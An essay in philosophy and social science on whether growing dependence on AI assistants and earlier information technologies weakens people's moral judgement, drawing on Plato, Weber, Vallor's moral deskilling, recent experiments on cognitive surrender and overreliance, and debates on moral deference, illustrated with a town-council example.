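# How dependence on information technology affects human judgement about ultimate values

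## What it means to judge a technology one depends on

People judge whether a technology is good for human life by their ultimate values, the things they think worth having for their own sake. Since antiquity, critics have feared that growing dependence on an information technology weakens this judgement or biases it in the technology's favour. If they are right, a society loses the ability to assess the technology at about the time it can no longer do without it. Defenders of writing, print and computers reply that these technologies have made people better at moral reasoning.

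Information technology, in the broad sense relevant to this dispute, is anything people use to record, transmit, organise or synthesise information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Technology and Moral Values* includes books, telephones, the Dewey decimal system and even a string tied round the finger as a reminder to buy groceries. AI assistants that draft arguments and offer verdicts are among the most recent examples.

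Suppose a town council bought an AI assistant three years ago that summarizes planning files, lists the considerations for and against each motion, and drafts members' speaking notes. The contract is now up for renewal, and the council has to decide whether to keep the assistant. Members can count the hours saved and compare the fee with a clerk's wages. But someone will eventually ask whether the council governs the town better than it used to, and to answer that, members will have to say what they mean by "better".

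### Ultimate and instrumental value

The hours saved have instrumental value, meaning they are worth having as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) shows how to find the ultimate values behind instrumental ones by repeatedly asking "What's good about that?" Saving hours is good because members can then read more files. Reading more files is good because decisions will fit the town's needs. Eventually a member will run out of reasons and answer that it just is good for people to have decent homes, or for residents to govern themselves. These are ultimate values, things people hold to be worth having or doing for their own sake. There seem to be many. The philosopher William Frankena's list of them, which the entry reproduces, includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, just distribution, adventure and a good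 reputation.

People often conflate the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the two in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012). "Ultimate" belongs to the contrast between ends and means. Calling self-government an ultimate value of the councillors therefore means that they treat it as an end, whether or not they are right to do so.

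The German sociologist Max Weber sharply distinguished reasoning about means from commitment to ends. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he published in 1919, he observed that a technician weighs costs and side effects but is usually given the end, whereas people facing ultimate problems are not. Medicine was one of his examples. Doctors learn how to preserve life, and medicine presupposes that they should, even when a dying patient begs for release. Whether life is worth living, and when, is a question outside medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Weber, he called formal, procedural rationality *Zweckrationalität* and rationality concerned with substantive values *Wertrationalität*, and he feared that modern institutions extend the first at the expense of the second.

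Weber thought that reasoning could give people some help with their ultimate commitments. A good teacher, he said, can show students which means an end requires, which side effects they must accept, and which ultimate position their practical stand commits them to. The students then have to choose, and Weber thought the choice could not be proved right, because ultimate positions conflict and no science can reconcile them. Many philosophers would disagree that such proof is impossible, but someone who argues that one ultimate value is better founded than another is still doing different work from the technician.

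An AI assistant could perhaps give the council everything Weber expected of the teacher, but the council would still have to choose. Its members need moral judgement to do so, which is the capacity to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it and reach a verdict for reasons they understand. A councillor exercises it when she sees that selling a car park would end the Saturday market, weighs the market against the forty flats a builder would put there, and casts her vote for reasons she could explain to a stallholder without her notes.

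### Use, reliance and dependence

A councillor who asks the assistant to find a by-law uses it. If she votes based on its summary without opening the file, she relies on it, because she acts on its output instead of doing the work herself. Dependence is reliance that has become hard or impossible to give up. A councillor may use the assistant every day without relying on it, because she checks everything, and another may rely on it heavily for a year without becoming dependent, because he can go back to paper within a week.

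Researchers on AI often use a weaker definition of dependence. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) use the word for making a tool part of routine practice because it is useful, efficient or necessary, and they regard this as usually reversible. They distinguish it from overreliance, which is trust beyond what the system can do, and from addiction, which is compulsive use despite harm. The 119 software practitioners they surveyed mostly described dependence in this mild sense. Many consulted a language model before documentation or colleagues, but they still checked its output. Such evidence shows how common reliance is, but it provides little information about what happens once people cannot stop using the technology.

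In a 1976 passage quoted in *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built it so deeply into a structure that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He added that American government and business had not needed computers to survive after the war. But they embraced the computer, and it then became essential to the society it had helped to shape.

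Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine replied by changing "computer" to "printing" throughout Weizenbaum's passage, which read just as well. Kelly argued that people came to depend on the press and the alphabet and were better off for it, so a technology's being pervasive and irreversible is no reason by itself to worry. This seems correct about dependence, since being unable to give something up is no harm if the thing is good. But Kelly judged that printing had left people better off as a lifelong reader and writer himself, and the dispute with the critics is over whether dependence spoils such judgements.

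### The general argument

Stated in steps, the critics' case runs as follows.

1. Assessing a technology well takes sound judgement about ultimate values.
2. Dependence on an information technology impairs that judgement, and deeper dependence impairs it more.
3. So the more a society depends on an information technology, the less well it can assess it.

The stakes also rise as a council depends more on the assistant. It can tolerate being wrong about the assistant when only one committee uses it, but not when the council runs everything with it.

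Watching whether council members keep choosing the assistant, as an economist might suggest, can't replace deliberation about ultimate values, because dependence makes the assistant harder to give up. The council might renew because the assistant has served the town well or because members have no other way to get through their files, and an observer can't tell which from the renewal alone.

The conclusion also requires that nothing else makes up for the loss, a condition its defenders tend to leave out. Printing, for example, may have weakened some powers of judgement while giving many more people access to many more arguments about the good life. Someone can therefore accept that dependence does some damage and still reject the conclusion.

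The argument relies mostly on the claim that dependence impairs judgement. *Three Species of Technological Dependency* (Gerrie, 2008) collects three twentieth-century accounts of how this might happen. On Gerrie's reading, the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse saw the comforts of industrial society as a kind of bribe that gives people a motive not to examine the system that provides these comforts. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought technology worked more like a cult, which people revere without knowing that they do, and they are scandalised to hear that it causes evil. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan explained the problem by habit, since practised users do not attend to their tools, just as speakers do not attend to their mouths.

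Marcuse's account predicts that those who gain most from a technology will be the worst judges of it. McLuhan's predicts instead that people will be blindest about the tools they know best, and that neighbours who use other tools can see what they miss. Gerrie prefers McLuhan's account, partly because it gives everyone a reason to join the discussion and leaves no elite to blame.

Gerrie's definition makes the argument too easy, though. He uses "technological dependency" for claims that features of technological practice "systematically prevent critical ethical judgement" of that practice, so the definition already includes impaired judgement. If dependence means only that a technology has become hard to give up, whether dependent people judge badly is an open question that evidence can help answer.

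A stronger version of the numbered argument adds that dependence and bad judgement each make the other worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes a scenario of "enfeeblement", in which people who hand over financial, career and relationship decisions to AI lose the ability to recognise inappropriate advice, and therefore hand over more.

### Why ultimate values are the hard case

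People have given up many skills to machines without losing the ability to assess the machines. A navigator who has forgotten how to steer by the stars learns that his satellite signal is faulty when he runs aground, and a shopkeeper learns that her calculator is broken when the till does not balance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, also uses the example of the stars and satellite navigation. It does not count the lost skill as a loss of power over one's life unless the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters to oneself, or acting on it.

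Research on reliance has mostly studied cases like the navigator's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the traditional measure, under which people should follow an AI system's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones, and over-rely when they follow an incorrect one. Researchers can apply this measure only if they know which recommendations are correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise observes that earlier work concentrated on domains with clear evaluation criteria, where researchers could compare human and machine outputs with established standards.

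Nobody can look up whether the council should sell the car park. Suppose it does, the flats are built and the market closes. If three years of using the assistant have made the members care less about markets, they will see nothing wrong with the result. If the sale was a mistake, they will have lost the concern that would have helped them notice it. This holds whether or not there are moral truths, because even if the members were wrong about the market's value, they would not find out the way a ship's crew discovers a navigation error by hitting a sandbank.

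People can also disagree about a whole technology because they rank values differently. Brey's *Evaluating the Social and Cultural Implications of the Internet* (2006) contrasts Esther Dyson with the Council of Torah Sages, a body of senior Orthodox rabbis in Israel. Dyson, an early enthusiast, thought the internet would let people take charge of their own lives. The council banned it from Jewish homes in 2000. The rabbis granted that it had benefits but ranked obedience to God's law above them. Brey recommends splitting such judgements into factual claims, which research can test, and value claims, which he sees no objective way to validate or refute. Dyson and the rabbis could agree on every fact about the internet and still judge it differently.

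People do get some feedback on their ultimate values, mainly through regret. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, people had sent personal messages that the assistant drafted and afterwards disowned them, with phrases like "it wasn't me". But regret depends on the same judgement that may have been distorted, so it will reveal a distortion that has left most of a person's values unchanged but probably not a thorough one.

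### Theuth and Thamus

The earliest known statement of the worry is a story Socrates tells in Plato's *Phaedrus*, available in Harold Fowler's translation on Perseus, Tufts University's online classics library. The Egyptian god Theuth has invented arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and writing, and he urges King Thamus to share them with the people. Thamus asks what use each one has and praises or criticizes it accordingly. When they come to writing, Theuth promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories.

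Thamus answers that one man has the ability to invent an art and another the ability to judge whether it is useful or harmful. He says that Theuth, as the father of letters, has been led by affection to credit them with the opposite of their real power. Thamus predicts that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory and grow forgetful. He says Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding", and that his pupils will read a great deal without instruction and have "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom".

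The complaint about memory is that people lose practice at remembering. The complaint about wisdom is more serious, because people who seem wise to themselves and others, but are not, cannot report that writing has failed them. Thamus says only that inventors judge their own inventions poorly, because they are fond of them as a father is of his children. The general argument extends this suspicion to users because they depend on the technology, a much larger claim that the story does not prove.

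Phaedrus objects that Socrates can make up tales of Egypt whenever he likes. Socrates rebukes him, saying that people once listened to an oak or a rock so long as it told the truth, whereas Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking. The rebuke also bears on Thamus, because Theuth's fondness for letters is a good reason to check what he says about them but does not make it false.

Thamus, whose warning Plato passed on in writing, judges from outside, since his people do not yet write. This frees him from the bias he finds in Theuth, but an outsider has a blind spot too. Postman (1992), in *Technopoly*, a critique of technological culture that opens with this story, accepts that writing damaged memory but faults the king for seeing only a burden and failing to imagine what writing would make possible.

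### Four conditions behind one worry

Writers who say that a society can no longer judge its technology may mean any of four things: its members cannot act on their judgement, their values have changed, they have no standard independent of the technology, or they have become less able to judge. Each can happen without the others, as four versions of the town council example show.

In one version, the council members agree that the assistant has made their meetings hollow, and they want to get rid of it. But the clerks have left, the planning office now sends nine hundred pages at a time, and the law sets deadlines, so they renew the contract. Their values have not changed, they have judged soundly, and they remember meetings without the assistant well enough to compare, but they have no way to act on their judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general predicament,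 in which an organisation keeps its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but still finds the system hard to stop because there is no workable alternative. It lists practical remedies such as fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for the changeover. A council in this position is not evidence that dependence impairs judgement, although from outside it looks just like a council whose judgement has been impaired.

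Another council used to prize open argument between neighbours and now prizes thorough preparation. Its members can explain the change and weigh a motion as well as ever. They know from the old minutes what their predecessors cared about, and they could cancel the assistant's contract at a month's notice. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on how the change came about. The members may have learned that open argument favoured the loudest among them, or they may have drifted towards whatever the assistant made easy without asking whether it was worth more.

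A third council governs a newly built town and has had the assistant since its first meeting. The council's values have not shifted, because it had none before the assistant. Its members reason carefully, and they too could cancel within a month. But they learned what good deliberation is by deliberating with the assistant, so when they ask whether it helps them deliberate well, they judge it by a standard they got from it. The Canadian philosopher George Grant thought modern societies as a whole were in a similar position. Postman finds a version of this problem in the *Phaedrus*. Writing changes what people mean by "memory" and "wisdom", he argues, but nobody notices because the words stay the same. A reader who says that books have made her wiser may be right in the new sense of the word and still miss Thamus's point.

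The last council has kept its values, its memory of how things were and its freedom to leave, but its members have lost some of their ability to judge. The councillor who cares about the stallholders cares as much as she ever did, but if a scheme would close the market and only page 140 of the planning file shows it, she no longer notices unless the summary mentions it. Philosophers of technology call this moral deskilling. Her votes alone would not reveal the loss because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a person can act against her own values with her capacities intact, for instance when she is short of time and lets an assistant draft a public comment that misstates her view. To find out whether the councillor has lost the skill or was only in a hurry, somebody would have to give her the file and plenty of time to read it without an assistant.

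## Moral deskilling: losing judgement through lack of practice

The councillor who overlooks the market on page 140 may be out of practice. Before the council bought the assistant, she read the planning files herself and learned from some of them that a scheme can hurt people its author never mentions, but for the past three years she has read summaries instead. The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the best-known case that changes like this can damage moral judgement in her 2015 article *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*.

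### Vallor's argument

Vallor is a virtue ethicist, so she starts from people's character, whereas other moral philosophers start from rules or consequences. In Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*, she says that actions and habits shape character, and that technology interests her because new technologies "transform our habits".

The idea that character comes from habit goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observed that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Children first do just things because an adult tells them to. With enough experience, they learn to see for themselves what a situation calls for. Aristotle called the mature form of this ability practical wisdom. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque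 AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes it as a sensitivity that no rule-book can capture. On this account, virtuous people recognise what needs doing and do it gladly.

Vallor adds technology to this account. Practical wisdom depends on moral skills, which people develop through practice when they have to decide something. Technologies take away some of these occasions. Her examples come from automated weapons, new media and social robots. A soldier practises restraint when he must decide whether a man in a doorway is a threat, and gets much less practice if he watches a weapon choose its own targets. Someone who nurses an ageing parent learns patience partly from the times they lose it, and a care robot that did the nursing would remove that chance to learn. If enough such occasions disappear, people's moral skills will weaken or never form.

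The councillor, who was once good at reading files, might see that judgement weaken, but the worry about young people is that theirs may never form. The philosopher Charles Ess predicts that by 2035 AI systems will undermine people's opportunities to acquire virtues as well as to practise them. The behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro is particularly concerned about children who grow up with these systems before they have learned to think critically, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

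Aristotle's text supports the worry about children better than the worry about adults. He thought that young people could master geometry but not practical wisdom, because practical wisdom takes long experience of particular cases. He also says that adults can forget a piece of reasoning but not practical wisdom, which seems to count against a theory of moral deskilling with Aristotelian roots. Elsewhere in the *Ethics*, however, he suggests that virtue lasts because good people exercise it more or less continuously, so Vallor can reply that technology interrupts this exercise. Even so, an Aristotelian should expect an adult with mature judgement to lose little of it in a few months of using an assistant, and should worry more about interruptions that last for years or begin in childhood.

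The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that automation had devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and other craftsmen. Other sociologists pointed out that the same machines created a demand for new skills in engineering and office work, and Vallor thinks information technology could likewise strengthen or weaken moral skill. But the analogy is weaker when it comes to correcting a loss of skill. Bad parts soon give a factory owner a reason to train new machinists. If a council has lost moral skill and gets angry letters about a decision, it needs that same skill to see that the letters are right. Vallor doubts that market and cultural forces now favour technologies that build moral skill, and suggests that someone may have to intervene.

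Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* reports that she finds it "absolutely incoherent" for a human being to be against technology, since people's tools have always shaped their moral lives. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, suggests that AI might build moral skill, for instance by filtering out distractions and highlighting ethical issues. The council could set its assistant to end every summary with a question, such as who uses the land now. Members would have learned something if they began to ask the question unprompted, but if they asked it only when it appeared on the screen, they would be depending on the assistant for that too.

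### One skill or several

Green compares moral judgement to flying. He writes that airlines could automate every part of a flight but use the autopilot only for the uneventful stretches. Take-off and landing demand the most skill, and a pilot who had lost that skill could not take over safely if the autopilot failed. Green thinks people can also run much of morality on autopilot, since most find it easy not to lie or steal, but they need their own skill for difficult cases, such as resisting pressure to do wrong.

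The comparison works only if moral judgement has parts, some of which people can lose while keeping the rest. Wood and Rebera's description of practical wisdom suggests that it does. The parts they describe include recognising what is morally relevant in a situation, weighing it, finding the mean between excess and deficiency, and resolving conflicts between courses of action that each have merit. A person could be good at one of these and poor at another. An assistant that summarises planning files for a council takes over much of the recognising but leaves the weighing to the members. If it instead recommends a vote and members still read the file, it takes over the weighing. A council that relies on summaries could therefore debate as vigorously as ever and still have lost skill in recognising what is morally relevant, because its members debate only what the summary contains.

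It also matters whether practice in one part of life helps in another. If it does, the councillor loses little by reading summaries, because she still has to decide whether to report a neighbour's teenage son and whether her mother can go on living alone. If it does not, nothing she does at home can replace reading the files, but the damage is limited to her council work. In either case, Vallor's conclusion about character as a whole follows only if technology removes occasions for practice across most of a person's life. Automated weapons could hardly do that, but general-purpose assistants might, because people use the same program for work and for personal messages.

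### Whether delegation frees attention

One argument for the assistant is that the councillor has better things to do than read nine hundred pages. Green himself asks whether AI that solved people's easier problems might let them concentrate on war, hunger and healthcare. Wood and Rebera's suggestion to treat judgement as a finite resource lends this argument some support. If the councillor can manage only a few hours of careful judgement a day, she should save them for more important matters than dropped kerbs.

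This is a good reply when people can tell in advance which decisions are easy. Pilots can, because every flight ends with a landing. But the sale of the car park looked routine until somebody remembered the Saturday market. Sorting the files into easy and hard already takes moral judgement, so if the assistant sorts them, the council has delegated the task it most needed to do itself.

The reply also depends on people putting the effort they save into something more demanding. In a November 2026 review of research on AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a study of Brazilian undergraduates who used AI to prepare a presentation. They finished sooner but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts, so whatever they did with the extra time did not make up for the understanding they had missed. People may also learn to handle hard cases by practising on easy ones. A new councillor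 may need to spend a year handling the dropped kerbs that an experienced one can probably delegate safely.

Some philosophers count a notebook or an assistant as part of its user's mind, and they would say the councillor has lost nothing as long as the assistant works. Green worries about the times when it doesn't. He argues that specialisation makes societies more productive but also more fragile, and that if people hand their most complex skills to AI, very few may be left who can tell when it is making a mistake.

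### Character or institutions

One critique of Vallor, from peace research, accepts that technological change can cause ethical deskilling. But it argues that technology probably does this more by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individuals' characters.

Suppose an army buys a targeting system so fast that the procedure no longer has time for the hour-long legal review that each strike used to get. Even if every soldier and lawyer is as conscientious as before, the army has become worse at telling right from wrong, because it has lost the step at which someone could object.

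The council could find out which problem it has by giving each member the car-park file and a free afternoon. If they all notice the market, their characters and skills are sound, and the problem is a procedure that gives them two days to decide on nine hundred pages. The council should then hire clerks and extend its deadlines rather than waste money on an ethics course.

Over a longer period the two accounts are harder to separate, because institutions largely determine who gets to practise. As Green says, pilots can still land an aircraft because airlines and pilots together chose to keep manual landings. A single pilot could not have kept up the skill against company policy. Likewise, a council that abolishes site visits loses a safeguard immediately, and some years later it will have members who have never visited a car park to ask what happens there on Saturdays. The critique seems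 right that the institutional damage comes first and is easier to repair, but it does not show that damage to individuals won't follow.

### Thinking with an AI at hand

Experiments can test how much practice people can lose before their thinking suffers. The recent ones mostly concern arithmetic, puzzles and trivia, but moral judgement also requires several of the abilities they test, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

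*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants could question the chatbot live. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used answers it had already produced. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

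| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live chatbot, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | Stored answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
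| 4 | | Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People with AI answered "I don't know" less often than people without it in every comparison. The largest drop, from 44% to 3%, is the widely reported result in the second line of the table. When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people with AI averaged 76 out of 100, and people without it averaged 30.

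Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI a little less often and overrode it more, and their accuracy rose, from 10% to 17% in the second experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes "willingness, not capacity", because people could recover some of their own judgement when they had a reason to.

The researchers also argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, since the chatbot was nearly always wrong. This goes too far, because participants did not know it was wrong, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to believe one about a film. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct. The experiments do show that people rarely held back from answering when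 given a fluent answer, even on questions they could not check from memory.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the quality of an assistant's advice on problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

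People working alone solved 46% of the problems. Those with the assistant solved 71% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the problems and followed about four in five of the wrong answers it gave them. Having the assistant raised their confidence by nearly twelve points, even though about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while staying in charge of the rest.

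In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice they asked for, compared with 20% for the other half. Surrender can therefore be reduced, but because the bonus and feedback were given together, their separate effects are unknown.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of this work for managers, warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may find their independent reasoning "gradually eroding through disuse". The experiments do not show this. In the second and third, each participant had to solve one problem, at a random point in the series, without the assistant. Participants with no time pressure or bonus got it right 47% of the time in the second experiment and 42% in the third, close to the 46% accuracy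 of people who worked alone throughout the first. The comparison is rough, because the samples differed and some participants reached the unaided problem before they had used the assistant at all, but it gives little sign that a few minutes of deferring to the assistant made people worse at these problems.

### Thinking after the AI has gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested for after-effects of AI use in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, and the group that had worked alone solved 73%. The AI group also skipped more, 20% against 11%. Since a wrong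 answer carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues take skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

The way participants were excluded weakens this first result. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the AI could help weak participants reach three. The rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 41 of the 163 in the other group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The researchers recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with a test of ability at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76% of the final questions right and the others 89%, and the AI group skipped more.

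How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, and those who had access but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the people who never had access, presumably because keener participants left it alone. The gap between asking for answers and asking for hints may therefore reflect differences between the participants as much as the way they used the AI.

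Part of the gap between the groups may be a benefit that the AI group missed, because the other group was practising fractions while the AI group was asking for answers. The results therefore support Vallor's argument, which is about missed practice, but they are weaker evidence that ten minutes of AI use wears away a skill adults learned at school. The skipping may have a different cause, such as annoyance at losing the sidebar. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working unaided feels harder and each use of the AI makes the next more tempting. They tested people only once, minutes after removing the AI, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

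Studies of students cover longer periods. In a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education, Walker and colleagues found 52 with strong evidence about cause and effect. Students seemed to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, American college students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one without it. In another, beginning programmers in Canada who had AI generate complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of what the programs did.

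The release of ChatGPT created a natural experiment on an adaptive mathematics platform, because students could easily paste word problems into a chatbot but not problems that used graphs. After the release, they spent less time practising the word problems than the graph problems, and under supervision they did worse on the word problems relative to the graph problems. This is close to what Vallor's argument would predict, since performance weakened on the problems where the tool had reduced practice.

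In other studies in the review, students learned more with AI than without it. Some who used chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on tests they took alone, and in two American studies the gains lasted between three days and a week. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last longer than that. Most of the papers are preprints, and the newer ones focus more on university students and scientific subjects.

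The nearest evidence for the loss of an established skill comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite an endoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as a sign that doctors who repeatedly rely on an AI's recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it. These doctors were experts who had developed their skill long before the AI arrived, so they are a better model for the councillor than students are. But the study was observational, so other changes in the clinics could account for some of the decline.

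### From films and fractions to moral judgement

The findings on persistence apply most directly to the council. The market appears on page 140, and a member who gives up at page 30 will miss it, however much she cares about stallholders. The experiment on reading comprehension most resembles her situation, and it showed the clearest increase in giving up.

Willingness also matters more in ethics than in arithmetic. Someone who can do fractions but can't be bothered is still good at fractions. Aristotle would not say the same of a judge who could see what justice required but seldom tried to, because for him virtue includes being disposed to act well. So a virtue ethicist need not be reassured when Marcoccia and colleagues describe the change as one of willingness and not capacity. Unwillingness would already be a moral failing, and over the years the person would also get less practice.

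The effects may be smaller in moral matters. Participants in these studies had no stake in the colour of a film team's uniform, whereas the councillor will meet the stallholders in the street. People may be less willing to give up moral opinions than opinions about trivia. They may also doubt that a chatbot has any authority on moral questions, and so surrender to it less often.

Moral decisions, however, lack immediate feedback. A council that wrongly sells a car park, for example, does not learn at once that it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants resisted bad advice much better when they had a bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. If the feedback was what helped them, moral decisions lack one of the main protections against surrender.

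Research on moral deskilling does not settle how these considerations balance. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers, 584 of which report data. It searched only for harms, so it cannot show whether technology does more harm than good. Even with this focus on harms, the work it found on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual and narrative reviews. It mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest effect consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection. Only 21 of the papers with data concern AI specifically, and these rely heavily on self-reports, which are a poor guide to what people have stopped noticing.

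### A direct test of moral judgement

None of the experiments above tests how well people make moral decisions alone after help with such decisions is withdrawn. Experiments in which a chatbot shifts people's moral verdicts do not show a loss of skill, since people can change their minds without becoming worse at judging.

A suitable study might randomly assign several hundred new councillors, magistrates or school governors to three groups for six months. One group would decide practice cases alone. Another would have an assistant that summarised each case and recommended a verdict. The third would have an assistant that only asked questions. Random assignment would avoid the weakness in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where participants chose their type of help. After the six months, the researchers would withdraw both assistants and give everyone the same new cases.

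They would need to score the results without deciding which verdicts were right. They could bury a consideration like the Saturday market deep in each file and record who found it. They could also change one detail that should matter, such as whether the stallholders have anywhere else to go, and one that should not, such as a stallholder's surname, and see which change affected people's verdicts. Afterwards, participants would explain their reasons to assessors who did not know which group each participant had been in. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a short measure of reflective reasoning in morally and epistemically charged decisions, might be an additional check.

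To separate ability from willingness, the researchers would pay half of each group to be thorough and give them unlimited time. If the people who had received recommendations missed more buried facts only when they were unpaid and hurried, they would have become less willing to look. If they missed more even when they were paid and had unlimited time, and still did so a month later, they would have failed to acquire a skill that the others had, as Vallor's argument predicts for beginners. Repeating the study with councillors who had served for twenty years would show whether people can also lose the skill after acquiring it. The prediction about children would remain untested, because ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign some children to grow up with a machine that makes their moral decisions.

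## Moral deference: taking verdicts from a machine

Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict because someone or something else gives it. A councillor defers in this way if she asks the assistant whether the council ought to sell the car park, reads that it ought not to, and votes no without knowing why. She may still have all her moral skill, but she hasn't used it. Vallor's worry about lost practice applies to her only if she makes a habit of this. Yet many people would feel that something had gone wrong the first time she did it, even if the verdict was correct and the market survived.

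Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called "Google Morals" that answers moral questions. He depends on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that, but he would be uneasy about an app that told him whether to eat a steak, even if its answers were true. He defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief because someone else holds it. A person who asks for advice, sees the reasons behind it and then relies on those reasons is therefore no longer deferring.

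Distrust of other people cannot fully explain the unease about moral deference, because the unease also arises when people defer to their former selves. Howell imagines a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should take his former self's word for it. But if he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief again for that reason alone.

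How bad deference seems depends on what the person takes from the adviser. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) discusses at length an example from Alison Hills (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and he tells her that eating meat is wrong. She believes him, and suppose she then stops eating it. Few people would object if she had relied on him only to learn whether pigs suffer, which Howell calls empirical deference. She might instead have asked him to weigh two things she already cared about, such as animals and her grandmother's feelings at Sunday lunch. This is derivative deference, in which the adviser works out what her own values imply. Howell finds foundational deference the most troubling, because Eleanor would adopt a new value that does not follow from those she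 already held.

He accepts that moral deference is sometimes appropriate, since young children have to defer and sociopaths often should. But he claims that, other things being equal, it has a defect that factual deference generally lacks.

### Hills's argument from moral understanding

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the defect by what Eleanor fails to gain. Her argument runs as follows.

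1. Morally ideal people do what is right for the reasons that make it right.
2. To do so they need moral understanding, which means grasping why a verdict is right.
3. Moral understanding is a set of abilities. People develop them through practice, and a bare verdict does not pass them on.
4. So someone who acts on a bare verdict falls short of the ideal, even if the verdict is true and she knows it.

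Hills lists six abilities that Eleanor would have if she understood why eating meat is wrong. She could follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She could reason from the explanation to the verdict and from the verdict to the explanation, and she could do both in similar cases.

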